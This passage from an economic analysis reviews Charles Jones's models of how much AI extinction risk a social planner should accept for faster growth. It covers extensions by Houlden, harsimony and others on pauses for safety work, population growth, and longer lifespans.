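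Jones applies the same reasoning within countries. In his calibration, an American who consumes more than $63,000 a year and has γ = 2 would prefer that nobody ever switched the AI on. But the AI has to run for the same length of time for everyone. Suppose half the population consumes the American average and the other half a quarter of it. The richer half would like the AI to run for 4.5 years and the poorer half for 18. A planner who counts everyone equally would choose about 14 years, at a 13 percent risk (own calculation). This is closer to the poorer half's preference because a given percentage rise in consumption adds four times as much to their utility. The richer half would be worse off than if the AI had stayed off, because they benefit only if it runs for less than ten years.

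People also differ in γ. Jones suggests in the SIEPR article that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may tolerate more risk than the average person. In the model, however, wealth makes people more cautious. Even with log utility, anyone who consumes more than $2.2 million a year has a v above 10 and would not want a single year of AI at a 1 percent risk. A very rich founder who goes ahead must therefore have a γ below 1, believe that δ is lower than 1 percent, or expect their own consumption to grow faster than 10 percent. Owning a share of the company would provide that faster growth, but the model leaves this out because it gives everyone the same growth rate.

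### Adding ordinary growth and time for safety work

Jones's planner chooses between growth from AI and no growth at all. This overstates the benefit of AI, because the United States has grown at about 2 percent a year without it. Tom Houlden's summary of the paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, changes this assumption so that the economy grows at 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off. In his version, growth and risk also unfold over time instead of arriving at once.

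With near-log utility (γ = 1.01), 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. With γ of 2 or 3, the planner no longer uses the AI at all. These results correspond to a discount rate of about 5 percent (own calculation). For log utility, the new stopping rule is

v(c*) + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/δ

where g₀ is growth without AI (own derivation). The right-hand side falls from 10 to 8, because the AI now adds only eight points to growth. The left-hand side gains a term because the future at risk is no longer flat. People in it would have grown richer anyway, so extinction destroys more. At a discount rate of 5 percent, this term is 0.4 and the planner runs the AI for 16 years.

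The discount rate cancels in Jones's version but not here. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the extra term is 1 and the planner stops after ten years. At 1 percent, the extra term is 2, which brings the left-hand side to 8 before the AI starts, so the planner never uses it, even with log utility (own arithmetic).

Houlden describes the overall effect of ordinary growth as pretty modest. That is fair when AI brings 30 percent growth, because ordinary growth adds only 2 percent. With γ = 2, it shortens the best period of use from 5 years to 3.6 (own calculation). But the effect is large at Jones's own 10 percent, where ordinary growth cuts the best period from a few years to zero for both cautious planners.

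Houlden also points out that the discount rate can represent extinction risks unrelated to AI. A 1 percent yearly chance that something else kills everyone reduces the value of the future just as a 1 percent discount rate does. In Jones's version, such a risk does not affect the decision, because ρ cancels. In Houlden's version, it makes the planner more willing to use the AI, because there is less future to lose. Neither version lets AI reduce these other risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a related criticism of static models in general, which treat stagnation as perfectly safe.

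In a further variation, the AI also raises population growth by n a year while it is running. Jones's rule becomes v(c*) = g/(δ − n). New people offset extinction risk because total utilitarianism counts both in lives. If n were half a percent, the effective risk, δ − n, would halve, and a planner with γ = 2 would run the AI for 11 years instead of 4.5, at a true extinction risk of 10 percent (own arithmetic). If n were as large as δ, the planner would never switch the AI off, even though extinction would eventually be certain. Houlden compares this to a well-known problem with maximising expected value, which recommends accepting any number of coin tosses between extinction and slightly more than double the present welfare.

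Jones mentions in his conclusion that it may be best to delay AI until safety research has lowered the risk, but he does not model the delay. Houlden does, assuming 30 percent growth from AI and a starting risk of 1 percent a year. He supposes that a six-month pause, during which the economy grows at 2 percent, would cut the annual risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In his results, the planner always runs the AI for longer after such a pause, but the pause usually lowers welfare. It raises welfare only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. In the best case it adds 3.27 percent to the discounted value of the future. In the cases where it lowers that value, it does so by about 0.4 percent, because it postpones the benefits of growth.

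Houlden lets the planner choose the length of the pause and assumes that each year of waiting cuts the annual risk by 10 or 20 percent. At 10 percent, a 5-year pause lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 percent. In his original 2024 table, pauses were worthwhile only when risk falls quickly and either γ or the discount rate is low. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind that table. The program had settled on choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. In the corrected version, a pause is optimal in some cases the original had missed, so the case against pausing for planners with a high γ is weaker than the post's main text implies.

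Houlden is cautious about all of these numbers. A pause improves safety only if people do safety research during it, and his model does not include spending on that research. The model also assumes that the planner knows δ. If the risk is uncertain, people may learn by waiting whether the AI is dangerous. Because extinction is irreversible, he thinks this could be another reason to pause.

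## Jones's second AI model: one gamble for very fast or infinite growth

The second model in Jones's 2023 paper avoids two weaknesses of the first. It includes the 2 percent growth that people could expect without AI, and it doesn't need an annual extinction risk that Jones made up.

The planner decides once whether to adopt AI, and the decision is permanent. Adoption carries a one-time risk δ of immediately killing everyone. If people survive, their consumption either grows at 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once in a singularity, depending on the case. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year forever. Survivors never have a reason to switch the AI off, because the risk has already passed. Jones calculates the largest δ the planner would accept rather than guessing its value, so readers can compare that limit with their own estimate of the danger. The cases here assume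 the same death rate with or without AI. If AI also helped people live longer, the answer would change a great deal.

### How to get the cutoff

Adopting AI raises expected welfare if the chance of survival times welfare with AI is larger than welfare without it:

(1 − δ) · U(AI) > U(no AI)

At the risk cutoff δ* the two sides are equal, so

δ* = 1 − U(no AI)/U(AI)

An AI that made the future 25 percent more valuable would justify a risk of up to 20 percent.

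To calculate U, Jones adds up utility over time as before, but now the population can change. It grows at the birth rate b minus the death rate m, while the weight on later welfare falls at the discount rate ρ. The weight on each future year therefore shrinks at a combined rate R = ρ − b + m. Jones sets ρ − b to 1 percent and m to 1 percent, so R is 2 percent and a constant level of utility lasting forever is worth 50 years' welfare. With today's consumption set to 1, welfare per person now alive is

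U(g) = ū/R − [1/(γ−1)] / [R + (γ−1)g]  when γ is above 1

The term ū/R is the value of a future in which everyone lives at the ceiling of utility from the first day. The rest subtracts the utility people lose while they are below the ceiling. Today they are 1/(γ−1) units below it, and growth shrinks that gap at a rate of (γ−1)g a year.

With γ = 2, the ceiling ū is 7 and the values are as follows (own arithmetic):

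- Consumption stays at today's level forever: 300
- Consumption grows at 2 percent: 325
- Consumption grows at 10 percent: 341.7
- Consumption becomes infinite at once: 350

The cutoff for 10 percent growth is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. For a singularity it is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 percent. With γ = 3, the cutoffs are 1.9 and 2.6 percent. With γ = 1.01, which Jones uses to approximate log utility, they are 35 and 93 percent.

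The second model's cutoffs for 10 percent growth are the risks at which AI no longer brings any gain, while the total risks of 33, 4 and 2 percent that the planner accepted in Jones's first model are the ones at which the planner does best. Jones remarks that the cutoffs confirm the first model's results, and the numbers are similar. But the comparable figures from the first model are the risks of running the AI so long that society gains nothing, which are about 61, 10 and 5 percent (own arithmetic). The second model is therefore stricter, partly because people who decline the gamble still get richer.

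δ* is a total risk, so it is comparable to the 5 percent median from the expert survey in Jones's slides. A planner with γ = 2 would narrowly refuse a 5 percent risk in exchange for 10 percent growth but accept it for a singularity. With γ = 3, the planner would refuse it in both cases.

Houlden's April 2024 summary describes a version of this model in which the planner discounts future generations at one rate and individuals discount their own later years at another. The cutoffs in that version may differ from those in the working paper.

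### Why infinite consumption adds so little

The next table gives the cutoff for a range of growth rates with AI, keeping Jones's other values. The 10 percent and infinite growth entries for γ = 2 and 3 are Jones's, and the rest are my own calculations.

| Growth with AI | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 18% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 10% a year | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 30% a year | 67% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
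| 100% a year | 88% | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| Infinite at once | 100% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

With log utility, tolerance of existential risk keeps rising as growth gets faster, but with γ = 2 or 3, most of the increase has already occurred when growth reaches 10 percent.

At 10 percent growth, consumption is ten times today's level after 23 years. With γ = 2, utility is then 6.9 and cannot exceed 7 however much consumption grows. A singularity is slightly better than 10 percent growth only because it skips those 23 years. The first ten years account for about 70 percent of the discounted difference between the two futures (own arithmetic). An economy growing at 2 percent takes 115 years to reach the same level, which is why 10 percent growth is still worth some risk.

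In the SIEPR article, Jones puts this more strongly and calls 10 percent growth "just as good as a singularity". That is a fair summary for γ = 2 or 3, where the singularity adds only 1 to 2 percent to welfare, but it is wrong for log utility, under which a singularity is infinitely better.

### The room below the ceiling

For a singularity, the cutoff reduces to a product of two fractions:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/R)

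Here v is the value of a year of life today and g₀ is growth without AI.

The fraction containing v is the gap between current utility and its ceiling, divided by the ceiling. With γ = 2 and v = 6, it is 14 percent, which is the highest existential risk a person would accept for infinite consumption if the alternative were today's living standard forever.

The fraction containing g₀ is the part of that room that ordinary growth would leave unfilled. Under Jones's values, g₀ and R are both 2 percent, so the fraction equals 1/γ. With γ = 2, ordinary growth would eventually deliver half of the discounted gain from a singularity, and the cutoff falls from 14 percent to 7.1 percent. With γ = 3, it would deliver two thirds, because the first increases in consumption then matter even more.

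The cutoff therefore depends on expected growth without AI, g₀. A planner with γ = 2 would accept a 9.5 percent risk for a singularity if g₀ were 1 percent, the full 14 percent if it were zero, and 5.7 percent if it were 3 percent (own arithmetic). In the SIEPR article, Jones also presents AI as a remedy for the slower growth that falling birth rates may bring. Anyone who shares that worry has reason to set g₀ below 2 percent and accept somewhat more risk.

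A higher assumed value of life also lowers the cutoff. For γ = 2, the cutoff is 9.1 percent at v = 4.5, the low end of the American range, and 13.5 percent at the international average of 2.7 (own arithmetic). A lower R reduces the cutoff too, because the slow gains from ordinary growth then count for more, though longer lives can reverse this.

With v = 6 and g₀ = R, the formula simplifies to

δ* = 1/(γ(1 + 6(γ−1)))

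Jones's table gives no results for γ between 1.01 and 2, but they are easy to calculate from the short form (own algebra and arithmetic).

| γ | Room below the ceiling | Part that ordinary growth leaves | Cutoff, singularity | Cutoff, 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 94% | 99% | 93% | 35% |
| 1.1 | 63% | 91% | 57% | 26% |
| 1.26 | 39% | 79% | 31% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 67% | 17% | 10% |
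| 2 | 14% | 50% | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 8% | 33% | 2.6% | 1.9% |

Utility is bounded in every row of this table, yet a planner with γ = 1.1 would still accept a more than 50% chance of extinction in exchange for a singularity. The highest extinction risk the planner would accept falls gradually as γ rises, with no jump at γ = 1. For a singularity, it drops below 50% at about γ = 1.13 and below 10% at about γ = 1.77.

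The cutoffs are therefore most sensitive to γ in the range that Jones leaves out. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) puts people's measured γ at around 1.5, where the planner accepts a 17 percent existential risk for a singularity and 10 percent for fast growth. Both are at least twice the corresponding figures for γ = 2. Estimates of γ vary widely, and raising it from 1.3 to 2, a difference that would hardly matter for many economic questions, lowers the singularity cutoff from 27 percent to 7 percent.

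### When any risk is acceptable

If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling and a singularity makes welfare infinite. Even if the chance of survival is one in a billion, expected welfare is still infinite, which exceeds the finite welfare of a world without AI. The cutoff is exactly 100 percent, so the planner would accept any risk except certain extinction.

Jones calls this conclusion "unappealing" and adds that a large literature in economics concentrates on γ above 1. He rejects the assumption because he can't accept the conclusion it leads to. This is a reasonable way to argue, but it excludes only γ of 1 or below. It doesn't exclude γ = 1.1, whose 57 percent cutoff many people would find just as hard to accept, and it gives no particular support to γ = 2.

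A defender of log utility could reply that the trouble comes from assuming infinite consumption, which nobody will ever reach. One reader commenting on the original blog version of harsimony's post expects AI to bring very fast growth for a while, then a slowdown once the economy can expand no faster than the speed of light, and finally no growth. If consumption instead jumped to a finite level and stayed there, a planner with log utility would accept a 46 percent existential risk for a thousandfold rise and 65 percent for a millionfold rise (own calculation). This avoids the absurd result, but the planner still accepts about even odds that everyone dies. A defender would have to accept that, or argue that gains that large are out of reach.

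Another reply is that a ceiling has odd consequences too. With γ = 3, the planner would turn down any amount of prosperity that carried a 3 percent chance of extinction, because no society could be more than about 8 percent better off than Americans are today. This depends on the ceiling being fixed. Houlden reports a suggestion from the economist Trammell that new products may raise it. Someone with unlimited wealth today can buy medicines and electronics that nobody could have bought a thousand years ago, so infinite wealth is probably worth more now than it was then. If AI brought inventions that raised the ceiling for γ = 2 from 7 to 8, and ordinary progress never did so, the cutoff for a singularity would rise from 7 to 19 percent (own calculation). Ordinary progress would presumably raise the ceiling too, but more slowly, so 19 percent overstates the effect. Even so, a modest change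 in the ceiling matters more here than the difference between 10 percent growth and infinite growth.

One can also hold that γ = 1 describes how people save without accepting the gamble. In Jones's formula, γ governs both how people spread consumption over time and how they regard a risk to everyone's survival. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same kind of utility function for a similar problem, warns that it isn't obvious how these two attitudes are related, or how either relates to patience and to fairness between generations, and advises treating results of this type with caution. The warning applies equally to γ = 2, since a planner who smooths consumption that much need not be as cautious about extinction as the formula implies.

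### Letting AI change the number of people

Jones holds the birth rate fixed whether or not society adopts AI. harsimony finds this silly, since an AI capable of producing infinite growth could surely affect births. The effect would be larger if AI made it possible to emulate human minds on computers, or if AI systems counted morally. harsimony therefore replaces b − m with a single population growth rate n and lets AI raise it.

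With infinite consumption, welfare per person now alive is ū/(ρ − n), so the result is very sensitive to n. Take γ = 2 and Jones's R of 2 percent, and suppose AI raises population growth by one percentage point. Then ρ − n falls from 2 percent to 1 percent, the value of the future with AI doubles from 350 to 700, and the cutoff rises from 7 to 54 percent (own arithmetic). If n rises as far as ρ, welfare becomes infinite and the planner again accepts any risk short of certain extinction, however high γ is. harsimony notes that for still faster population growth the formula gives acceptable risks above 100 percent. Those figures are meaningless because the sum the formula was meant to represent is no longer finite.

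The ceiling on utility therefore limits what a planner will risk to make people richer, but under total utilitarianism it does not limit the value of adding people. harsimony tries two ways of limiting that value.

In the milder version, welfare depends on the logarithm of the population, so each doubling of the population adds the same amount of welfare. harsimony likens this to the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that maximises the expected logarithm of a gambler's wealth and so avoids ruin. The acceptable risk in this version approaches 100 percent as population growth rises but never reaches it.

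The derivation is flawed because harsimony sets the starting population to 1. This simplifies the algebra, and harsimony justifies it on the grounds that shifting and scaling a utility function changes nothing. But extinction already has a fixed value of zero, and the logarithm of 1 is also zero. A population that stayed at its present size forever would therefore be worth no more than an extinct one, and the planner would accept almost any gamble. The starting population matters for the same reason the constant ū matters in the utility of consumption.

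The stricter version also applies the CRRA formula to population, which puts a separate ceiling on the value of extra people. With today's population as the starting point, further growth then makes almost no difference, and the planner requires a 92 percent chance of survival.

harsimony compares the versions for a case in which AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year:

| Version | Acceptable risk |
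|---|---|
| Jones's own model | 30% |
| AI raises population growth | 52% |
| Logarithm of population | 36% |
| CRRA formula for population | 8% |

The 30 percent matches Jones's cutoff for an AI that also halves the death rate, so it isn't comparable with his 7.1 percent. The 36 percent must come from different settings than the post's simplified formula, which gives more than 50 percent when population growth doubles. The 8 percent is about the cutoff Jones found for a singularity with γ = 2, because once extra people add next to nothing, only the gain in consumption is left.

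harsimony counts a median of 25 percent among published guesses at the chance of an AI catastrophe, and asks whether the planner in most of these versions would simply go ahead. On these figures the planner would, except in the version with a ceiling on both consumption and population. But the answer mostly reflects how the planner values people who do not yet exist, a question on which the value of a statistical life provides no evidence.

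The post also raises the problem of repeated decisions. A society that adopted a new technology whenever its risk fell below the cutoff would take a series of gambles. If the gambles offer more people, a total utilitarian planner accepts the same odds each time, which makes eventual extinction almost certain. If the gambles offer more consumption and γ is 2, they become less attractive as society gets richer. At ten times today's consumption, a year of life is worth 69 years of consumption instead of 6, and the planner would accept only a 0.7 percent risk for a singularity (own arithmetic).

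## The same gamble when AI also makes people live longer

So far, the one-time gamble has offered survivors only higher consumption. With γ = 2, the planner accepts at most a 4.9 percent chance of extinction for 10 percent growth. Jones then supposes that the yearly death rate also falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent if humanity survives, because an AI that could raise growth that much might also find cures for cancer and heart disease. Without AI, consumption still grows at 2 percent and the death rate stays at 1 percent.

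The table gives his risk cutoffs.

| γ | 10% growth, death rate unchanged | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity, death rate unchanged | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives raise the cutoff for the two cautious planners by about 24 percentage points in every case. With consumption alone, the planner with γ = 2 accepts more than twice as much risk as the planner with γ = 3, but with longer lives their cutoffs differ by only a few points. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2 percent, the cutoff for γ = 2 would be 25.8 percent (own arithmetic), so raising growth to 10 percent adds only about three points.

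### Why lower mortality counts for so much

Jones explains that extinction risk and lower mortality are "in the same units". Extra consumption raises welfare only through the utility function, which flattens as people get richer. A lower death rate isn't subject to this flattening because, like extinction, it changes how likely people are to be alive.

This is clearest in his first AI model. If people also die of ordinary causes at a rate m, a person's chance of surviving T years of AI use is e^(−(δ+m)T), where δ is the annual extinction risk, so only the sum of δ and m matters. Suppose an AI carried an annual extinction risk of 0.5 percent and cut the ordinary death rate by 0.5 percentage points. People would get all the extra consumption with the same chance of dying in a given year as before.

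In the one-time gamble, the planner weighs an immediate risk against a lasting fall in the death rate. The combined discount rate, R = ρ − b + m, is 2 percent without AI and 1.5 percent with it. A constant level of utility lasting forever is therefore worth 50 years of that utility without AI and 66.7 years with it. A planner who cared about nothing else would adopt AI if the chance of survival times 66.7 exceeded 50, and so would accept any risk below 25 percent.

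For a singularity, the full cutoff combines this lifespan part with the cutoff for consumption alone (own algebra, from Jones's formula):

1 − δ* = (R with AI / R without AI) × (1 − cutoff for consumption alone)

With γ = 2, this gives 0.75 × 0.929 = 0.696, so the cutoff is 30.4 percent. Longer lifespans account for 25 percentage points of that, and consumption accounts for the other 5.4. For 10 percent growth, the same multiplication is accurate to within about a third of a percentage point.

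The lifespan part, 1 − 0.015/0.02, depends only on the death rates and the combined discount rate. It does not include γ or the value of a year of life, so the long debate over how fast consumption loses its value and the evidence from dangerous jobs have almost no bearing on it.

Jones chose the halving as an illustration and calls it a large change. The next table shows what smaller and larger cuts would justify, assuming 10 percent growth and his other values (own calculation, except for the halving).

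| Fall in the death rate | New yearly death rate | Lifespan part | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| One tenth | 0.9% | 5% | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| One quarter | 0.75% | 12.5% | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| One half | 0.5% | 25% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Three quarters | 0.25% | 37.5% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| No more ordinary deaths | 0 | 50% | 53.0% | 51.1% |

Even a one-tenth fall in the death rate doubles the cutoff for γ = 2. If that fall came with a singularity, the cutoff would be 11.8 percent, against 7.1 percent without it (own arithmetic). The cutoff rises almost linearly, by roughly five percentage points for each tenth off the death rate, because in this model the value of extra years does not flatten out as the value of consumption does.

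### When caring about the future makes the gamble more attractive

If AI does not make people live longer, a planner who gives more weight to later generations accepts less extinction risk. As R falls towards zero, the singularity cutoff for γ above 1 also falls to zero, because extinction would destroy an endless future, while a singularity can raise each year's welfare only up to the ceiling.

Longer lives reverse the result. Jones shows this by lowering ρ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. The lowest and highest rows of the next table differ greatly. The entries at 1 and −0.45 percent are his, and the others are this report's calculations, all for a singularity with γ = 2.

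| ρ − b | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.5% | 20.8% |
| 1% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 0 | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| −0.25% | 3.9% | 68.0% |
| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91.2% |

When ρ − b is −0.45 percent, R is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. A future without AI is worth about 180 years of constant welfare, and a future with AI is worth 2,000. A planner would accept about a nine-in-ten risk of extinction to get the future with AI. With γ = 3, the cutoff is almost the same, at 91.0 percent. If ρ − b fell slightly, to −0.5 percent, the future with AI would have infinite value, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction, no matter how sharply utility curved.

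The 3 percent rate in the top row could describe an impatient planner, or one who expects dangers other than AI. In Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), people discount the future only because they might not be alive to enjoy it. If they come to believe extinction is more likely, they become more impatient, and Growiec and Prettner conclude that this weakens the incentive to invest in preventing extinction. Applied to Jones's gamble, an extra 2 percent annual risk of extinction that AI does not affect would raise ρ − b from 1 to 3 percent. The cutoff for a singularity would fall from 30 to about 21 percent, and the cutoff for 10 percent growth from 29 to about 18 percent (own arithmetic).

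Longer lives would be nearly worthless in this calculation if the discount rate were much higher. Growiec and Prettner put the rate in macroeconomic models at about 5 percent a year, but they cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which the average adult discounted the future by about 33 percent a year, with massive uncertainty around the estimates. At 33 percent, halving mortality justifies a risk of only about 1.5 percent (own arithmetic). A social planner has little reason to copy the impatience people show in experiments over small sums of money, but the 25 percent figure depends heavily on assuming a patient planner.

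### More years or more people

The formula for R depends on the birth and death rates only through their difference. An AI that raised the birth rate by half a percentage point and left mortality unchanged would therefore justify the same risk as one that halved mortality. This is because the planner counts total years of life, whether they come from existing people living longer or from new people being born.

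In Jones's calculation, births stay at a fixed share of the population while deaths fall, so population growth is permanently faster. If ρ is 2 percent and b is 1 percent, the population is constant without AI but grows by 0.5 percent a year with it, becoming about 12 times as large after 500 years (own arithmetic). In the case with a cutoff above 90 percent, population growth almost cancels the discount rate, so distant descendants account for nearly all the value.

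Jones anticipates the objection and answers it with a second example, in which the same number of people, N, is born every year and each lives for a fixed number of years, LE. Without discounting, welfare is proportional to (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c). Doubling LE doubles the population, which then stays constant. The planner breaks even when (1 − δ) × 2 = 1, so the cutoff for δ is 50 percent. In a September 2023 draft, Jones made the same point with a world that lasts 10,000 years and has a million births a year. Halving a 1 percent death rate raises its population from 100 million to 200 million, and the cutoff again approaches one half.

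Jones concludes that permanent population growth is not important to the result. That is right about the direction, since fixed births still leave a very high cutoff, but his example leaves out discounting. With a fixed number of births a year, the lifespan part is

1 − (ρ + m with AI)/(ρ + m without AI)

and it can never exceed 50 percent when mortality halves (own derivation). The next table applies this to a singularity with γ = 2 and compares three assumptions about births (own calculation, with an initial birth rate of 1 percent).

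| Births after AI halves the death rate | Cutoff, ρ = 2% | Cutoff, ρ = 0.55% |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 1% of the population, as in Jones | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| Same number of babies each year | 22.6% | 34.3% |
| Fall until the population is constant | 7.1% | 3.1% |

A low discount rate still raises the cutoff when the number of births is fixed, but only to 34 percent instead of 91. The gain disappears if people respond to longer lives by having fewer children and the population stays the same. If people live twice as long and half as many are born, the total number of years lived doesn't change. Birth rates have fallen in most countries as people came to live longer, so the case in the bottom row is plausible.

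Growiec and Prettner reach the same conclusion by another route. When the population is constant, their social planner discounts the future only for the risk of extinction, and individual mortality does not affect the discount rate because every death is matched by a birth. They also consider planners who care about average rather than total welfare in each period. Such a planner gains nothing from a larger population, and by Growiec and Prettner's formula lower mortality would not raise the acceptable extinction risk, whatever happened to births (own inference).

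The 25 percent can also be defended without total utilitarianism, by counting only people alive today. A person who cares only about her own life has a combined rate of ρ + m, and the birth of other people would do little to make up for her early death. If she discounts her future at 1 percent, halving mortality lowers her combined rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, and she accepts the same 25 percent risk. She accepts 16.7 percent if her personal discount rate is 2 percent, and 50 percent if she does not discount at all (own arithmetic). *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) also starts by counting only people who already exist.

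Houlden summarises a version of the model with separate discount rates for individuals and the planner, which partly supports this view. If people discount their own lives at 1 percent and AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, a singularity is worth any risk up to 25 percent when utility is bounded. With a steady number of births, the planner's rate cancels because it scales the value of every future lifetime equally (own derivation), so the cutoffs above 90 percent disappear. In his slides for a talk at the International Monetary Fund, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) cites the journal version of his paper and also gives 25 percent as the risk worth taking to halve mortality.

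### Many deaths and one extinction

The mortality result assumes that the certain death of 10 percent of the population is equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Jones concedes that many people would reject this assumption.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a purely selfish person should not distinguish between ordinary death and human extinction, since either ends her life with the same probability. People who care about their descendants should, because births can make up for ordinary deaths but nobody is left to have children after extinction. They connect this with earlier work by the economist Robson on the evolution of preferences, which found that a gamble is better when it affects individuals independently than when it affects everyone together with the same odds.

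Jones's planner cares about all future people but still treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of people, again because the birth rate is fixed. If 10 percent of people die, the survivors have children at the usual rate, so the population stays 10 percent smaller forever than it would have been, and a tenth of the future is lost. A 10 percent chance of extinction also means losing a tenth of the future on average, but the two losses are equal only because the population never recovers from the deaths.

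Real populations often do recover. Suppose that after 10 percent of people died, the survivors closed half of the remaining gap every 20 years. A 10 percent chance of extinction would then be 2.7 times as bad as losing those 10 percent if R is 2 percent, and nearly 8 times as bad if R is 0.5 percent (own arithmetic). Anyone who thinks the population would recover after a catastrophe should reject the symmetry, and more firmly the more weight they give to the far future.

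If births replace people who die, saving lives adds fewer years to the total than Jones's formula assumes. Population recovery undermines the equivalence between extinction and ordinary deaths, and so lowers the value placed on preventing ordinary deaths. The table of birth assumptions shows the size of that effect. Recovery does not by itself lower the cutoffs, since the model already counts every future year as lost in an extinction.

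Some people think extinction is worse than the lost years of life, because it would also end human history and everything people have built. Growiec and Prettner give this argument but question it, because the past may be valuable only for what it offers the living, and expected welfare may already include whatever value the future has. In a model like Jones's, an extra penalty for lost generations would count them twice, but a penalty for the loss of art, knowledge or the species itself would not. If a planner regarded extinction as twice as bad as the welfare it destroys, every cutoff would halve (own arithmetic). For γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the cutoff would fall from 29 percent to 14.5 percent, still three times what Jones's original planner accepts for growth alone.

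Jones's later work on safety spending also relies on the symmetry. A March 2025 draft compares the danger from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, or about a million American deaths. A 0.3 percent chance of killing everyone puts each American in the same danger, so the comparison works for people who consider only their own risk, but it understates the case for spending if that chance of extinction is worse than a million deaths.

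### Whether the later years are worth as much

In Jones's model, utility levels off as consumption rises but not as people live longer. A person's 150th year adds as much utility as the 30th at the same consumption, apart from discounting. This may be wrong, since someone who has raised a family and finished a career might want a second century less than she wanted the first. Evidence from dangerous jobs can't settle this, because the workers have perhaps 40 years ahead of them. Bostrom's model allows the value of extra years, as well as extra consumption, to diminish.

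In Jones's defence, discounting already reduces the value of distant years, and much of the gain from lower mortality comes early. Suppose the person who discounts her own future at 1 percent and faces a 1 percent yearly chance of death gave no value to anything more than 100 years away. She would still accept a 16.5 percent risk to halve her death rate, and about 10 percent if she looked only 50 years ahead (own calculation). Both figures are well below 25 percent but larger than anything consumption alone justifies at γ = 2.

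The calculation also assumes that people spend the added years in good health. A medicine that kept people alive in poor health would be worth less, but the model has no variable for health.

### Whether the years require the risky AI

The planner in this model chooses between adopting AI and living with a 1 percent death rate forever. But medicine also improves without AI. American death rates would halve in 58 years if they kept falling by 1.2 percent a year, the rate of decline Jones found for 1960 to 2007.

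Suppose the death rate without AI fell by 1.2 percent a year until it reached 0.5 percent and then stayed there, while AI lowered it to 0.5 percent immediately. For γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the cutoff would be about 13 percent instead of 29 percent (own calculation), because AI would bring forward a gain that was coming anyway. Ordinary economic growth halved the singularity cutoff in the previous model for the same reason.

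Specialised AI might speed up medicine without the risk of extinction. Jones cites protein folding, drug discovery and the evaluation of medical and other images as signs that AI can reduce mortality. These uses need a much less capable system than one that can do all research by itself, which is the kind many experts fear. If safe methods could achieve half of the fall in mortality, the risky AI would be worth an extinction risk of up to 18.5 percent. If they could achieve all of it just as quickly, the cutoff would be 4.3 percent (own calculation). This is slightly lower than if nobody lived longer, because the safe future that extinction would destroy is also longer.

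A supporter of going ahead can answer that a general system would presumably find cures that narrower tools miss, and that more people will die if we wait. At a 1 percent death rate, about 10 percent of the people alive today die within ten years, and halving the rate would save nearly half of them. Bostrom compares the choice to deciding on a risky operation for a patient whose health will otherwise decline. One consideration is whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

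The model can be used to decide whether to delay adoption. Suppose that γ = 2, growth is 10 percent, the death rate is halved, and adopting AI today carries a 10 percent risk of extinction. Waiting ten years is then better only if it reduces that risk to about 5 percent or less (own calculation). A planner who expects safety research to reduce it further than that should wait, even though a 10 percent risk is well below the cutoff for adoption. The cutoff compares adopting now with never adopting, so a risk below it doesn't show that adopting now is better than waiting.

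### How plausible a halving is

Jones does not estimate how likely AI is to halve mortality. Halving mortality is also a much stronger assumption than it sounds, because in his model the yearly chance of death is the same at every age. With a constant death rate of 1 percent, life expectancy is 100 years, and halving the rate doubles it to 200. An article from Stanford's economic policy institute therefore describes the potential gain as a chance to live to 200 (SIEPR). Growiec and Prettner also assume a constant death rate, which economists call "perpetual youth", and describe it as not fully realistic.

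Real death rates roughly double every eight years of adult life. Halving the death rate at every age would therefore give people the death rates of those about eight years younger, adding only about eight years to life expectancy. The American figure of 77 in 2000 would rise to about 85 instead of 154. In the version with fixed births and no discounting, the lifespan part would be about 9 percent (own arithmetic), compared with the 50 percent Jones found.

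Medicine would have to stop ageing to hold the death rate constant at 0.5 percent a year. That is roughly the risk an American faces at age 50, and everyone would have to keep it for life. Curing the diseases Jones names would not be enough. Cancer and heart disease together cause about two in five American deaths, but the people saved from them would still age and die of something else.

Jones's earlier work on medicine also suggests caution. In the model he built with Hall, even a steep rise in health spending raised life expectancy only to about 81.5 years by 2050, and extra spending did least for the oldest, who account for most deaths. Those estimates are based on twentieth-century medicine, and an AI that transformed biology could do far better. But they show how far the assumed gain in life expectancy goes beyond past experience.

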